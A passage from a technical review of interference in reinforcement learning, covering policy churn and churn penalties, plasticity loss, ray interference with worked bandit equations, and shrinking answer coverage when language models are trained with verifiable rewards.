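The appendix describes the last agent as a larger network, though it is apparently the one with larger batches. Apart from that agent, the methods ranked in the same order on interference and performance. The online-aware agent also gained more in Cart-pole, where the plain agent had more interference. This pattern supports the interference explanation better than the size of any single gain, because a method that helped for unrelated reasons would probably not help most where interference was greatest. However, two tasks are too few to establish it.

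The experiments did not test whether online-aware agents generalize better or worse to unfamiliar states. The objective gives no reason to expect worse generalization. Online-aware training does require more computation, because the agent makes 5 to 20 inner updates for each update it keeps.

### Why churn is not the same as harm

Churn includes both good and bad changes, so measuring it does not require a target for each test state. This makes churn easier to measure and control than interference. In a value-based agent, researchers can measure value churn, the change in the value estimates, or policy churn, the change in the agent's preferred actions.

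Tang and Berseth's figure that a single update changes the greedy action in 10% of states comes from *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022). Across 15 Atari games, the average was about 9% for Double DQN, a variant of DQN that reduces overestimated values, and 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a memory. At a rate of 10%, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its greedy action about a million times per state. The researchers also asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, but the true figure was about one.

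Most of these changes cannot be improvements, since in Pong the greedy action still changed in about 5% of states per update after the agent's play had become practically optimal. Most cannot have been serious mistakes either, because the agent's performance stayed the same. Many states offer several equally good actions. For example, an agent may be able to reach the same place by going up and then left or left and then up. An update that changes the greedy action from one of these to another causes churn without interference.

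To look for causes, Schaul and colleagues trained Double DQN normally for 50 million frames and then changed one aspect of training at a time. Churn stayed high when they fixed the distribution of training data or replaced bootstrapped targets with observed returns. It fell sharply only when the agent was limited to learning a linear function of the network's features. They conclude that churn mainly comes from noisy updates to a network in which each update can affect every state.

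Churn can therefore occur without two of the three conventional causes of interference in reinforcement learning, changing data and moving targets. Both may still matter for interference. Bengio and colleagues found that updates with bootstrapped targets helped less at nearby time steps, a difference that counting changed actions cannot reveal.

Churn can help agents explore. DQN agents usually explore by occasionally choosing a random action. When Schaul and colleagues turned these random actions off after the first 2% of training, Double DQN still performed well in many games, because its preferences kept changing and made it try different actions. In another variant, the agent chose its actions with the target network, which stayed the same for 7,500 updates at a time. This sometimes lowered performance even with random actions, and performance often collapsed without them.

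However, the agents had much more churn than they needed for exploration. Most of the benefit remained when the network that chose the actions was refreshed only about once every 1,000 updates, although some games benefited from more frequent changes. A learning rule that widens the gap between the value of the best action and the values of the others also reduced churn, and the agent could still learn without random actions.

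### Penalizing churn

Tang and Berseth argue that churn causes harm by compounding, which they call the chain effect. An update shifts value estimates at states outside the batch, and some of these shifts change which action has the highest estimated value. The shifted values and actions then enter the targets for later updates, and those updates cause more churn.

For example, suppose the two actions at state s′ have estimated values of 5.0 and 4.9, and an unrelated update raises the second to 5.4, which changes the greedy action. If γ is 0.99 and the transition to s′ gives no reward, the target for the preceding state rises from 4.95 to 5.35, although the agent has learned nothing new about s′. A target network delays this error but copies it at the next refresh.

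Their method, CHAIN (Churn Approximated Reduction), adds a penalty to the usual loss. At each update, the agent draws a training batch and a separate reference batch of M transitions from its replay buffer, and minimizes

L(θₜ) + (λ/M) Σ [Q(s, a; θₜ) − Q(s, a; θₜ₋₁)]².

L is the ordinary TD loss on the training batch, the sum runs over the reference batch, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty compares the current weights with the previous weights θₜ₋₁, because the ideal comparison would use the weights that the update is about to produce, which the agent does not have yet. As a result, the penalty partly reverses the churn from the last update. For agents with a separate policy network, a second version penalizes changes in the policy.

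The penalty opposes changes whether or not they are right. For example, if the estimate at a reference state has just moved from 3.0 to 3.2, the penalty pulls it back towards 3.0 equally strongly whether the correct value is 1 or 5. The agent may therefore lose some helpful generalization along with the interference.

The researchers tested the method with Double DQN on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, using six runs per game. The penalty consistently sped up learning and raised the final score, with the largest gains in Asterix and Seaquest. They also measured churn in Breakout, where it fell significantly, as did the share of states where the greedy action changed. They did not measure whether the remaining changes made the estimates more or less accurate, so lower churn and higher returns are only indirect evidence of reduced interference.

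A simpler way to reduce churn is to make smaller updates. Tang and Berseth tried this by varying Double DQN's learning rate and how often it refreshed its target network.

| Double DQN without the penalty | Asterix | Freeway |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 15.05 | 49.21 |
| Half the learning rate | 19.26 | 55.83 |
| One tenth of the learning rate | 16.20 | 49.20 |
| Target network refreshed a fifth as often | 11.36 | 50.76 |
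| Target network refreshed five times as often | 18.26 | 54.33 |

They conclude from experiments like these that slower learning cannot solve churn. The conclusion fits TD3, an agent with separate policy and value networks, whose score in a simulated walking task fell from 4,059 to 2,775 when they halved the learning rate. But halving it improved Double DQN in both games, which suggests that the default was too high. Some of the churn penalty's benefit in MinAtar might therefore come from compensating for a poorly chosen learning rate. A comparison with a tuned Double DQN would have settled this.

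Other results raise doubts about the chain effect as an explanation. In Implicit Q-learning, the policy does not affect the value networks during training, so the two kinds of churn cannot amplify each other. Penalizing value churn still raised the average score on five of six datasets in which a four-legged robot learns to cross a maze. The largest gain was from 54 to 72, several others were within the noise, and on the sixth dataset the score fell from 74 to 67. So the penalty may improve learning without breaking any chain between the policy and the values.

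In TD3 and SAC, which both have separate policy and value networks, penalizing value churn helped only slightly, while penalizing policy churn often helped more. Tang and Berseth suggest that the target network already limits value churn in these agents. Combining the two penalties did not easily improve results further.

The effect was larger in big networks. PPO, a policy-gradient method that also learns a value function, had more policy churn as its networks grew. On a simulated four-legged robot task, a version with networks four times wider than usual scored 3,014 without the policy penalty and 4,917 with it. This fits the 2023 finding by Liu and colleagues that wider networks have more interference, though the PPO result concerns changes in the policy rather than errors in the value estimates.

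There is some evidence that churn includes useful generalization. In TD3 and SAC, Tang and Berseth found that the agent's value estimates were higher on average for the actions its policy preferred after an update than for those it preferred before, even at states outside the training batch. They warn that this improvement may be illusory because churn also affects the value estimates. They leave the good and bad effects of churn on generalization as an open question.

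### Churn and the loss of plasticity

A penalty on churn might also help an agent that has to learn a series of tasks. Tang and colleagues connect churn to plasticity through the neural tangent kernel, the matrix of overlaps between states. Consider two states whose gradients each have length 1. If their overlap is 0, the network can change either estimate without affecting the other. If the overlap is 0.99, the matrix is

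| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| State A | 1 | 0.99 |
| State B | 0.99 | 1 |

Its eigenvalues are 1.99 and 0.01, so the network learns quickly when both estimates should move in the same direction, but 199 times more slowly when they should move apart. If the overlap reaches 1, the matrix has rank one and the network cannot separate the states with small steps. High overlap causes churn and also slows or prevents the learning of new distinctions.

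According to Tang and colleagues, a network tends towards this condition as it works through a series of tasks. It prefers simple solutions in which the gradients of different states are strongly correlated. When the task changes, these correlations remain, so updates for the new task cause more churn, which reduces the rank further. Their method, C-CHAIN, keeps a churn penalty in place throughout the series:

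penalty = ½ E[(f(x; θ′) − f(x; θ))²],

where f is the network's output, x is an input from the reference batch, and θ and θ′ are the weights before and after an update. Their analysis finds that the penalty has two effects. It reduces the overlap between different inputs, and it adjusts the effective step size according to the gradients of the reference data.

Tang and colleagues tested C-CHAIN on 24 series of tasks built from four groups of environments, including ProcGen and MinAtar, and report that it improved performance and did better than related methods in most of them. The score was the average return on whichever task the agent was learning at the time, so an agent could score well while forgetting every earlier task. The result is therefore evidence about plasticity, the ability to learn new tasks, and only indirectly about interference.

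The two explanations of poor generalization and lost plasticity are also in tension. Tang and colleagues associate lost plasticity with a low-rank kernel, and their penalty reduces the overlap between inputs. They point out that, at the limit, this would make the network behave like a lookup table. Lyle and colleagues found that TD learning raised the update rank of Atari agents and argued that such networks memorize instead of generalizing. Both could be right if agents do best with an intermediate amount of overlap, or if early training on one task has a different effect from long training on many. Either way, a high rank alone does not show that a network is healthy.

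*Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* proposes changing the network instead of adding a penalty. Its InterpLayers combine a fixed pathway with a trainable one, and the input determines how much each contributes. Updates cannot alter the fixed pathway, which should limit how far the outputs drift.

More recent measurements suggest that loss of rank is not universal. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) tracked the kernel's rank in ten series of changing tasks. It compared reinforcement learning with neuroevolution, which improves networks by selecting among random variations instead of following gradients. None of the neuroevolution methods lost rank. Among the reinforcement learning methods, PPO and a version of PPO that resets inactive units lost rank in MiniGrid, a set of small grid environments. The version with resets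 also lost rank in Cart-pole and Acrobot when the effects of the actions were reversed.

These results are for policy-gradient agents, so they do not directly test the theory for DQN. Rank also depends on which states are sampled. In MiniGrid, every method's rank changed with the size of the room, because a random walk encountered fewer distinct views in the larger room. A fall in rank therefore does not necessarily mean that the network has become less able to learn.

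## Plateaus when the agent generates its own training data

Unlike DQN, which reuses old experience from a replay buffer, a policy-gradient agent usually trains only on data from its current policy, so it gets little useful experience of tasks it cannot yet do. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) argue that this dependence on the current policy can combine with interference to stall learning for long periods.

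Ray interference combines interference between tasks that share parameters with a coupling between performance and learning, in which a task the agent does badly also gives it little to learn from. Schaul and colleagues consider each fairly harmless on its own. They use "task" for any part of the objective whose score adds to the total, such as a room in a game, an opponent or a starting point.

### A bandit with two contexts

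Their main example is a contextual bandit, which has no bootstrapping, no sequences of actions and no random rewards. The agent sees context 1 or context 2 and chooses action 1 or action 2. It earns a reward of 1 if the two numbers match and 0 otherwise. The agent tries to maximize J₁ + J₂, where J₁ and J₂ are its probabilities of choosing the matching action in contexts 1 and 2.

The policy has one weight for each context, θ₁ and θ₂, and a bias θ₃ that both contexts share. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the success rates are

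J₁ = σ(θ₁ + θ₃) and J₂ = σ(θ₂ − θ₃).

Raising the bias makes action 1 more likely everywhere, which helps in context 1 and hurts in context 2. Since the slope of σ is σ(1 − σ), the gradients are

∇J₁ = J₁(1 − J₁) · (1, 0, 1)

∇J₂ = J₂(1 − J₂) · (0, 1, −1).

The dot product of the two directions is −1 and each has length √2, so the cosine between the gradients is −1/2, whatever the agent has learned so far.

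The agent follows the sum of the two gradients. When steps are small, each success rate changes at a speed equal to the dot product of its own gradient with that sum. If f₁ stands for J₁(1 − J₁) and f₂ for J₂(1 − J₂), the equations of motion are

rate of J₁ = f₁(2f₁ − f₂)

rate of J₂ = f₂(2f₂ − f₁).

The positive term in each bracket comes from the task's own updates, and the negative term comes from the other task's effect on the shared bias. Task 2 stalls or gets worse whenever f₁ is at least twice f₂. Schaul and colleagues call a region winner-take-all if one task improves there while every other task stalls or declines. When both success rates are close to zero, f is almost equal to J, so an agent is in a winner-take-all region if one success rate is more than twice the other. If starting points near zero are spread evenly over all directions, about 59% of them lie in one of these regions.

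### The extra factor of current success

Suppose the agent succeeds half the time in context 1 and a tenth of the time in context 2. Then f₁ = 0.25 and f₂ = 0.09, and the equations give

rate of J₁ = 0.25 × (0.50 − 0.09) = +0.1025

rate of J₂ = 0.09 × (0.18 − 0.25) = −0.0063.

The weaker task gets worse. A supervised learner with the same policy and weights behaves differently because it receives the correct action for each context and maximizes log J₁ + log J₂. The gradient of log J is ∇J divided by J, so each task's weight in the update is 1 − J instead of J(1 − J). The directions of the two tasks' gradients stay the same, so their cosine is still −1/2.

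| | Task 1 (success 0.5) | Task 2 (success 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy weight, J(1 − J) | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| On-policy rate of change | +0.1025 | −0.0063 |
| Supervised weight, 1 − J | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Supervised rate of change | +0.025 | +0.117 |

The supervised rate for task 2 is 0.09 × (2 × 0.9 − 0.5) = 0.117, so the weaker task now catches up. The supervised update differs from the on-policy update only in lacking the factor J. The on-policy update has this factor because the agent learns only from trials in which it chooses the correct action, which are a fraction J of the total, whereas the supervised learner is given the correct action on every trial.

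Tasks still interfere under supervised learning. When two tasks have success rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the stronger one declines at a rate of 0.063 while the weaker one improves at 0.153. But a task that gets worse under supervised learning gains weight in later updates, which corrects the imbalance. Under on-policy learning, a task with a success rate below one half loses weight as it gets worse.

### Saddle points and slow recovery

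The damage is small when the two tasks start at success rates of 0.5 and 0.1. In the equations, the weaker task's rate falls to about 0.084 while the stronger task's climbs to about 0.81, and then the weaker task starts to recover. When the tasks start at 0.1 and 0.01, the weaker task's rate falls to about 0.0001 before it recovers. By then the agent has almost completely learned the other task.

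Once task 1 is solved, f₁ is zero and nothing lowers task 2's success rate, J₂, any more. J₂ then improves at a rate of 2J₂²(1 − J₂)². When J₂ is low, a tenfold drop in it makes this rate about a hundred times slower, but makes the supervised rate, 2J₂(1 − J₂)², only about ten times slower. The table shows how long task 2 then takes to reach a success rate of one half, in arbitrary units.

| Success rate when the other task is solved | On-policy | Supervised |
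|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 54 | 2.8 |
| 0.001 | 506 | 4.0 |

On-policy learning stops completely at four points, where each success rate is 0 or 1. The point where both tasks are solved is stable, and the point where both success rates are 0 is unstable. The other two, where one task is solved and the other has a success rate of 0, are saddle points, which attract the agent from some directions and repel it in others. An agent that has been in a winner-take-all region moves towards a saddle point, slows down near it, and only then turns towards the optimum.

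Schaul and colleagues define a plateau as a point where the learning curve stops flattening and begins to steepen again. In this bandit, plateaus lie on the line J₁ + J₂ = 1, where total success rises at the rate

ε = 2J₁²(1 − J₁)².

This is 0.016 at success rates of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.0002 at 0.99 and 0.01. The researchers prove that the supervised learner has no saddle points or plateaus. The proof that it has no plateaus concerns the sum of log-probabilities it maximizes, not its success rate.

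### Simulated learning curves

The simulations started from a total success of 0.2 out of a possible 2. About 20% of the on-policy runs passed through a very flat plateau, with ε at most 0.00001. By the formula above, the success rate on the neglected task is then at most about 0.2%. In a version without sampling noise, half of the runs met a plateau with an ε of roughly 0.0001 or less. At an ε of 0.0001, learning took about ten times as long as on a path where both tasks improved together. Runs that started with more unequal success rates on the two tasks were more likely to meet a flat plateau.

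To separate the two ingredients, the researchers compared four settings.

| Setting | Tasks share parameters | Agent's own policy generates the data | Ray interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy learning with shared parameters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separate networks, or a table | No | Yes | No |
| Learning from uniformly random actions | Yes | No | No |
| Supervised learning | Yes | No | No |

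Removing either interference or on-policy data was enough to reduce the plateaus. A tabular on-policy agent still has the saddle points and still learns slowly when its success rate is low. But because it has no interference, learning one task never lowers its success on the other, so fewer runs come close to a saddle point.

Adding tasks produces more plateaus. In runs with eight contexts and eight actions, the agent typically learned about three tasks before its first plateau. After that, most learning curves looked like staircases, with one new task learned at each step, and the plateaus grew exponentially longer.

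Schaul and colleagues suggest two reasons for the growing delays. The last tasks have suffered interference during all the earlier stages, so their success rates are far lower than at the start. A new task may also compete with everything the agent already knows. An update that improves the new task slightly damages the old ones, whose updates then repair the damage and undo most of the improvement. Only changes that leave the old tasks unaffected last, and finding them takes time. The researchers did not test these explanations against each other.

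Replacing the simple policy with deeper or wider networks did not qualitatively change the results. Adding actions that were wrong in every context made learning easier, because avoiding them helps on every task.

### Diagnosing ray interference

If the tasks are known, a researcher can test for interference by tracking each one separately and looking for tasks that stall while others improve, then improve again later. Training a separate network for each task on the same fixed data can confirm the diagnosis.

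If only the total score is available, the first sign of ray interference is a plateau in a single run's learning curve. Averaging over many runs tends to hide plateaus because they occur at different times. The researcher can then run control experiments that reduce interference by changing the network's size or structure, or reduce coupling by fixing the training data or learning from a different policy's behaviour. If the plateaus disappear, ray interference was the likely cause.

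Both controls matter, because a policy-gradient agent can get stuck even with one task and no shared parameters. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with a single state and three actions. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, repeat it with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. If the agent initially chooses these actions with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, it is close to the best policy after 100 updates. Swapping the first two probabilities increases this to more than 7,000 updates, and the probability of the best action falls at first. The second-best action now starts out more likely than the best one, so it gets larger updates and becomes the agent's most likely choice.

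*Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) proves that such delays can be exponentially long in problems with many states, even when the agent has separate parameters for each state, computes exact gradients and starts from a reasonable policy. More varied training data could also shorten these delays. The disappearance of a plateau with off-policy data is therefore weak evidence of interference unless separating the tasks' parameters also removes the plateau.

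### Three kinds of remedy

Schaul and colleagues describe three approaches but do not develop a full remedy. The first is to reduce interference, for example by giving each task its own output layer, routing tasks through different parts of the network, or adjusting gradients that conflict. Most of these methods require the designer to know what the tasks are.

The second approach is to make learning depend less on the agent's current performance. The agent can learn from exploratory data or another agent's experience, sample neglected tasks more often, or receive intermediate rewards for early progress. A designer can also train a separate network for each task and then train a single network to imitate them all. The third approach is to let the agent learn its tasks one after another and use methods from continual learning to protect what it already knows.

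Even a small proportion of random actions can weaken the coupling. In the general form of the theory, each task's gradient is a weight f(J), which depends only on current success, multiplied by a direction. A saddle point exists if f(0) = 0 for at least one task, meaning that the agent learns nothing from a task it always fails. Suppose 10% of the training data comes from uniformly random actions. With two actions, the correct one then appears with probability 0.9J + 0.05, and the weight becomes

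f(J) = (0.9J + 0.05)(1 − J).

A task with zero success now has a weight of 0.05 instead of 0, so the condition for a saddle point no longer holds. A task with a 1% success rate gets about six times its on-policy weight. When two tasks have success rates of 0.5 and 0.1, the weaker one now improves at a rate of 0.0002 instead of declining at 0.0063.

This remedy is weaker when there are many more than two actions. With a thousand actions, making 10% of choices at random would produce the correct one only once in 10,000 trials. Many off-policy methods also reweight their data to recover the on-policy gradient, and an exact correction would restore the original factor J. Still, the result goes against the usual view that off-policy data makes learning less stable, and Schaul and colleagues write that it surprised some of them.

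They also warn that some common techniques could make the problem worse. A curriculum that favours tasks with fast recent progress gives even more training to the task the agent is already learning fastest. Bootstrapping may have a similar effect if values improve faster where the targets are already accurate. Prioritized replay could help or hurt. Schaul and colleagues list it as a possible remedy, but in experiments by Fedus and colleagues, Rainbow's version strengthened the shifts in training data between parts of a game.

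### From bandits to deep agents

The exact results apply to the bandit with two contexts and two actions. For other problems with two tasks, Schaul and colleagues show that f(0) = 0 produces plateaus near the saddle point if f is smooth and the gradient directions hardly change there. They extend the argument only partly to more than two tasks and rely on simulations for the rest.

The argument extends from bandits to deep reinforcement learning by analogy. A game with several rooms resembles a bandit with several contexts, and an agent that plays badly will rarely produce the data it needs to learn a later room. The coupling could be stronger in the game, because a real agent tends to return to places where it already finds reward, whereas the bandit's contexts all appear equally often. But learning one task can also help a large network learn others, and the total score may not be a sum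 of separate parts.

Some agents trained on many tasks at once show no visible plateaus. Schaul and colleagues suggest that the tasks may not interfere with each other, that helpful transfer between tasks may outweigh the interference, or that the architecture or training method may prevent or hide plateaus. They add that an agent may still learn its tasks one at a time without a visible plateau. These explanations are reasonable, but they make the theory hard to refute from learning curves alone.

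Plateaus also occur in supervised learning. Schaul and colleagues discuss work by Saxe and others on deep linear networks, which learn the strongest pattern in their data first and reach a plateau before learning each new one. They see a resemblance to ray interference, but note that low performance does not slow learning in the same way. They also say it is unclear whether learning one pattern damages another.

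The most direct test in deep agents is the restart experiment by Fedus and colleagues, who present their results as confirming Schaul and colleagues' suggestion that Montezuma's Revenge suffers from this kind of interference. The results are better evidence for interference than for the coupling between learning and data generation. Restarting both separated the weights and changed the training data, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of either. The agents were also value-based and learned from replay, which should weaken the coupling.

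### Later work on the success factor

More recent studies have examined the factor J separately from interference. In *Delightful Policy Gradient*, Osband (2026) simulated 100 independent problems with ten actions each, using exact gradients that did not overlap between problems. Ordinary policy gradients still learned more slowly than a method that gives relatively more weight to problems with low success rates.

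This seems to contradict the claim that coupling is harmless without interference. Step size probably explains the difference. Osband gave every update the same total length, so a large gradient from an easy problem left less of the step for the hard ones. Problems can therefore compete for a limited amount of change even if they do not share parameters. Schaul and colleagues did not fix the update length in their equations, and they counted very flat plateaus instead of comparing overall speed.

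Osband's method multiplies each update by a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when an unlikely action turns out well. On handwritten digits, where the agent learned only whether its guess was right, the method closed about half the gap between policy gradients and supervised learning. In the two-context bandit without a baseline, the multiplier for a correct action is 1/(1 + J), which falls from 1 to 1/2 as the success rate J rises from 0 to 1. The method can therefore at most double a hard task's weight relative to an easy one, and a task with zero success still gets zero weight. Mei and Osband prove that the method avoids the long delays in the three-action example, but they construct a case with shared parameters in which it can settle on a suboptimal policy.

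Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that the choice of algorithm changes the success factor. Each method they study maximizes an increasing function of the success probability. REINFORCE maximizes the probability itself. Rejection sampling, which trains only on correct answers, approximately maximizes its logarithm, and GRPO approximately maximizes the arcsine of its square root. Substituting the resulting weights into the two-context bandit changes the outcome at success rates of 0.5 and 0.1.

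| Method | Weight of a task with success rate J | Rate of change of the weaker task |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | J(1 − J) | −0.0063 |
| Osband's method, no baseline | J(1 − J)/(1 + J) | −0.0003 |
| GRPO, idealized | √(J(1 − J)) | +0.009 |
| Rejection sampling, idealized | 1 − J | +0.117 |

The idealized GRPO update can still improve one task at the expense of another, but only if J(1 − J) is at least four times as large for the stronger task, rather than twice as large. The last two rows assume a very large number of samples. With a fixed number of samples, the weight again falls to zero at zero success, because a group with no correct answers gives no learning signal.

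The factor can greatly affect accuracy in a large network. In *Planning to Learn*, Osband (2026) trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, on the ImageNet dataset, once to maximize the probability of the correct label and once to maximize its logarithm, as in ordinary supervised learning. Both runs used the known labels to compute their gradients, so neither had to explore or guess. Maximizing the probability gave an expected accuracy of 4.2%, while maximizing the logarithm gave 62%. Both runs used the same learning rate, so tuning might narrow the gap. Osband attributes the gap to how the objectives divide learning between examples, using a model in which examples do not interfere. ResNet-50 uses the same weights for every example, so interference is possible, but the experiment does not show whether it contributed to the gap.

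The same study found cases where the factor helps. Supervised learning gives the most weight to the examples furthest from success, including some that it cannot fix before training ends and others with wrong labels. When at least 20% of the labels in a dataset of handwritten digits were wrong, maximizing the probability itself gave fewer errors on average than maximizing its logarithm. On ImageNet, a loss that starts close to the logarithm and shifts towards the probability late in training improved accuracy by 1.0 to 2.4 percentage points over ordinary supervised learning at a constant learning rate.

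Easy tasks can also help an agent reach hard ones. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analysed a small transformer that learns to carry out sequences of operations and gets a reward only for the correct final result. If the training sequences increase gradually in length, learning the shorter ones makes the slightly longer ones possible, and the model improves steadily. If there is a large jump in length, the model plateaus for a long time before it suddenly improves. In this theory, the gap in difficulty causes the plateau, even if learning short sequences does not harm performance on long ones.

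A plateau on hard tasks can therefore mean that easier tasks are interfering with them, or that the easier tasks have not yet helped enough. Researchers must also distinguish these cases in language models. *POPE* (2026) uses ray interference to explain why a model that is learning easy problems may stop making progress on hard ones.

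## Interference between problems in language models trained on their own answers

In RLVR, a language model learns from its own answers to thousands of problems, using the same weights for all of them, so both conditions for ray interference are present. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) argue that under these conditions, learning to solve some problems makes correct answers to others less likely, and coverage shrinks even while average accuracy rises.

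### How training on one answer changes another

Suppose the model trains on answer y to problem x, and that this answer has advantage A. A small policy-gradient step then changes the log-probability of answer y′ to another problem x′ by approximately

Δ log π(y′ | x′) ≈ α · A · [∇ log π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y′ | x′)].

This is the same gradient product as in supervised and TD learning, with the advantage in place of the error. A correct answer normally has a positive advantage, so training on it makes y′ less likely if the overlap in the brackets is negative. A wrong answer normally has a negative advantage, so training on it makes y′ less likely if the overlap is positive. The overlap is probably positive when a wrong answer to one problem and a correct answer to another start with the same steps, so making the wrong answer less likely also makes the correct one less likely.

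Computing these overlaps for a model with billions of weights is very expensive. Nguyen and colleagues instead stored answers written by the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) and recorded how an update changed their log-probabilities. They used two averages:

signed influence = E[Δ log π(y⁺ | x′)], over correct answers y⁺

squared influence = E[(Δ log π(y | x′))²], over all answers, right or wrong.

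Negative interference here means a negative signed influence. If four correct answers change by −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.1, the signed influence is the mean change, −0.05, and the squared influence is the mean of the squared changes, 0.03. Squared influence, like churn, ignores the direction of the changes.

### Accuracy up, coverage down

The experiments used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The training set, DeepScaleR, has about 40,000 mathematics problems. Each of the 500 updates used 64 problems and eight answers per problem. Before training, the base model wrote four answers to each training problem, and these answers served as the probe set. The test problems came from MATH500 (500 competition problems), Minerva (272 undergraduate questions in mathematics and science) and the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions (30 problems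 each).

In the 1.5B model, average pass@1 on the test sets rose throughout training, but pass@256 fell below the base model's level after about 300 updates and kept falling. Over the same period, the signed influence fell, the squared influence grew, and the base model's correct answers became steadily less likely. The other two models showed similar trends.

To connect interference with coverage, Nguyen and colleagues drew random pairs of checkpoints from the training run. For each pair, they measured how much the log-probability of correct answers to test problems and pass@128 changed from the earlier checkpoint to the later one. The two changes were strongly correlated on all four benchmarks. This is weaker evidence of a connection than it sounds, because both quantities drift downwards during training, so checkpoints further apart will tend to differ more in both, whatever the cause.

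### Why likely answers gain the most

On-policy sampling favours answers that are already likely, even when there is only one problem. Suppose a model has two correct answers to a problem, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, and a separate adjustable score for each answer. The expected REINFORCE update raises each score in proportion to the answer's probability times the failure rate. This gives 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for the likelier answer and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for the other, so the likelier answer's lead grows. Supervised training on both answers raises the scores by 0.4 and 0.8, so the rarer answer catches up. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a study of how models learn to exploit faulty checkers, shows that when equally rewarded answers are trained with exact gradients, the log of their probability ratio grows at a rate proportional to (π₁ − π₂)(1 − p), where π₁ and π₂ are the answers' probabilities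 and p is the total success rate.

Nguyen and colleagues found the same tendency in their models. As training went on, the models' answers became more typical of the base model, while the base model's full range of answers became less likely. The models improved most on problems whose correct answers were already likely under the base model, and correct answers had started out less likely on the problems where the models got worse. The winner-take-all dynamics of the two-context bandit would produce this pattern.

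Penalizing one wrong answer can also make the model's favourite wrong answer more likely. Suppose the model gives its favourite wrong answer with probability 0.7, another wrong answer with probability 0.2 and the correct answer with probability 0.1. If it samples the less likely wrong answer, a step of size 0.5 with an advantage of −1 lowers that answer's probability to 0.11, raises the favourite's to 0.81 and lowers the correct answer's to 0.085. The harm comes from an unlucky sample, since the policy gradient averaged over all possible samples would have raised the correct answer's probability.

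The reward in these experiments can also make wrong answers more likely without any influence from other problems. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer in the required box earned −0.5, and anything else earned −1. If a group contains seven boxed wrong answers and one unboxed answer, each boxed answer gets an advantage of about +0.35, so training makes it more likely.

The clearest sign of a habit spreading between problems comes from Minerva. The Qwen models sometimes write Python code in their answers and sometimes reason only in prose. Before training, prose was more accurate on the training problems, but code was more accurate on Minerva. During training, the models almost entirely stopped using code, including on Minerva. The 1.5B model's pass@256 on Minerva fell from 70.7% to 65.1%. Its pass@1 there rose from 16.8% to 24.0%, so training improved single-answer accuracy overall, even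 if losing code hurt it. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether keeping the use of code would have preserved coverage.

### Clipping and the KL penalty

GRPO uses clipping to guard against large changes in the policy. It compares each token's current probability with its probability under the policy that produced the batch, and stops pushing the token's probability further once the ratio leaves a set range (here, 0.8 to 1.2). Clipping acts only on answers in the batch. Nguyen and colleagues found that the ratios in the training batch stayed stable, while those for the probe answers moved outside the range more and more as training continued.

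Many trainers also add a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The usual version is the reverse KL, which averages log(π/π_base) over the current model's answers, where π and π_base are the probabilities of an answer under the current and base models. Answers that the current model rarely produces contribute little to this average. Suppose the probability of the correct answer to a problem falls from 0.01 to 0.0001. The chance of solving the problem in 256 attempts drops from 92% to 2.5%, but the reverse KL is only about 0.009. The forward KL, which averages log(π_base/π) over the base model's answers, is about 0.036.

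Nguyen and colleagues argue that reverse KL does not prevent the loss, but they did not include it in their own runs. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, tested a KL penalty of this kind in a single run with a 7B Qwen model. Pass@256 was 70.3% with the penalty, 68.4% without it, and 69.1% for the base model. Pass@1 was 23.8% with the penalty and 25.0% without it. The penalty therefore seems to protect some coverage but slightly reduce accuracy.

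### SELF

Nguyen and colleagues propose a remedy called SELF (Selective Examples with Low-likelihood and Forward-KL). The model first answers each problem greedily, always choosing the most likely next token. If the answer is correct, SELF leaves the problem out of the reinforcement learning update. SELF also replaces the reverse KL with a forward KL, which in practice means continuing to train the model to reproduce the base model's answers. Generating the greedy answers takes extra time, but the smaller updates save about as much.

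The table gives pass@1 followed by coverage, in per cent. Coverage is pass@1024 for AIME and pass@256 for the other benchmarks.

| Model and benchmark | Base | GRPO | SELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 9.7 / 75.9 | 15.2 / 67.8 | 14.3 / 80.9 |
| Qwen 7B, AIME 2025 | 7.0 / 67.6 | 14.1 / 58.6 | 14.6 / 72.0 |
| Qwen 7B, MATH500 | 59.7 / 96.0 | 80.4 / 92.8 | 79.8 / 97.8 |
| Qwen 7B, AIME 2024 | 16.9 / 81.8 | 28.0 / 84.8 | 25.8 / 89.6 |
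| Llama 3B, Minerva | 8.3 / 49.3 | 15.8 / 50.7 | 17.0 / 57.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Minerva | 16.8 / 70.7 | 24.0 / 65.1 | 23.1 / 68.8 |
| Llama 3B, AIME 2024 | 3.5 / 53.7 | 11.8 / 49.3 | 13.3 / 51.7 |
| Llama 3B, MATH500 | 26.6 / 91.4 | 54.1 / 88.2 | 52.1 / 91.0 |

GRPO lowered coverage in ten of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark and raised it in two (the fourth and fifth rows). Both increases are small. On AIME one problem is worth 3.3 points, and on Minerva the increase amounts to four problems. SELF had higher coverage than GRPO in all 12 combinations, but lower coverage than the base model in the last three rows. Its pass@1 was lower than GRPO's in seven combinations and higher in five.

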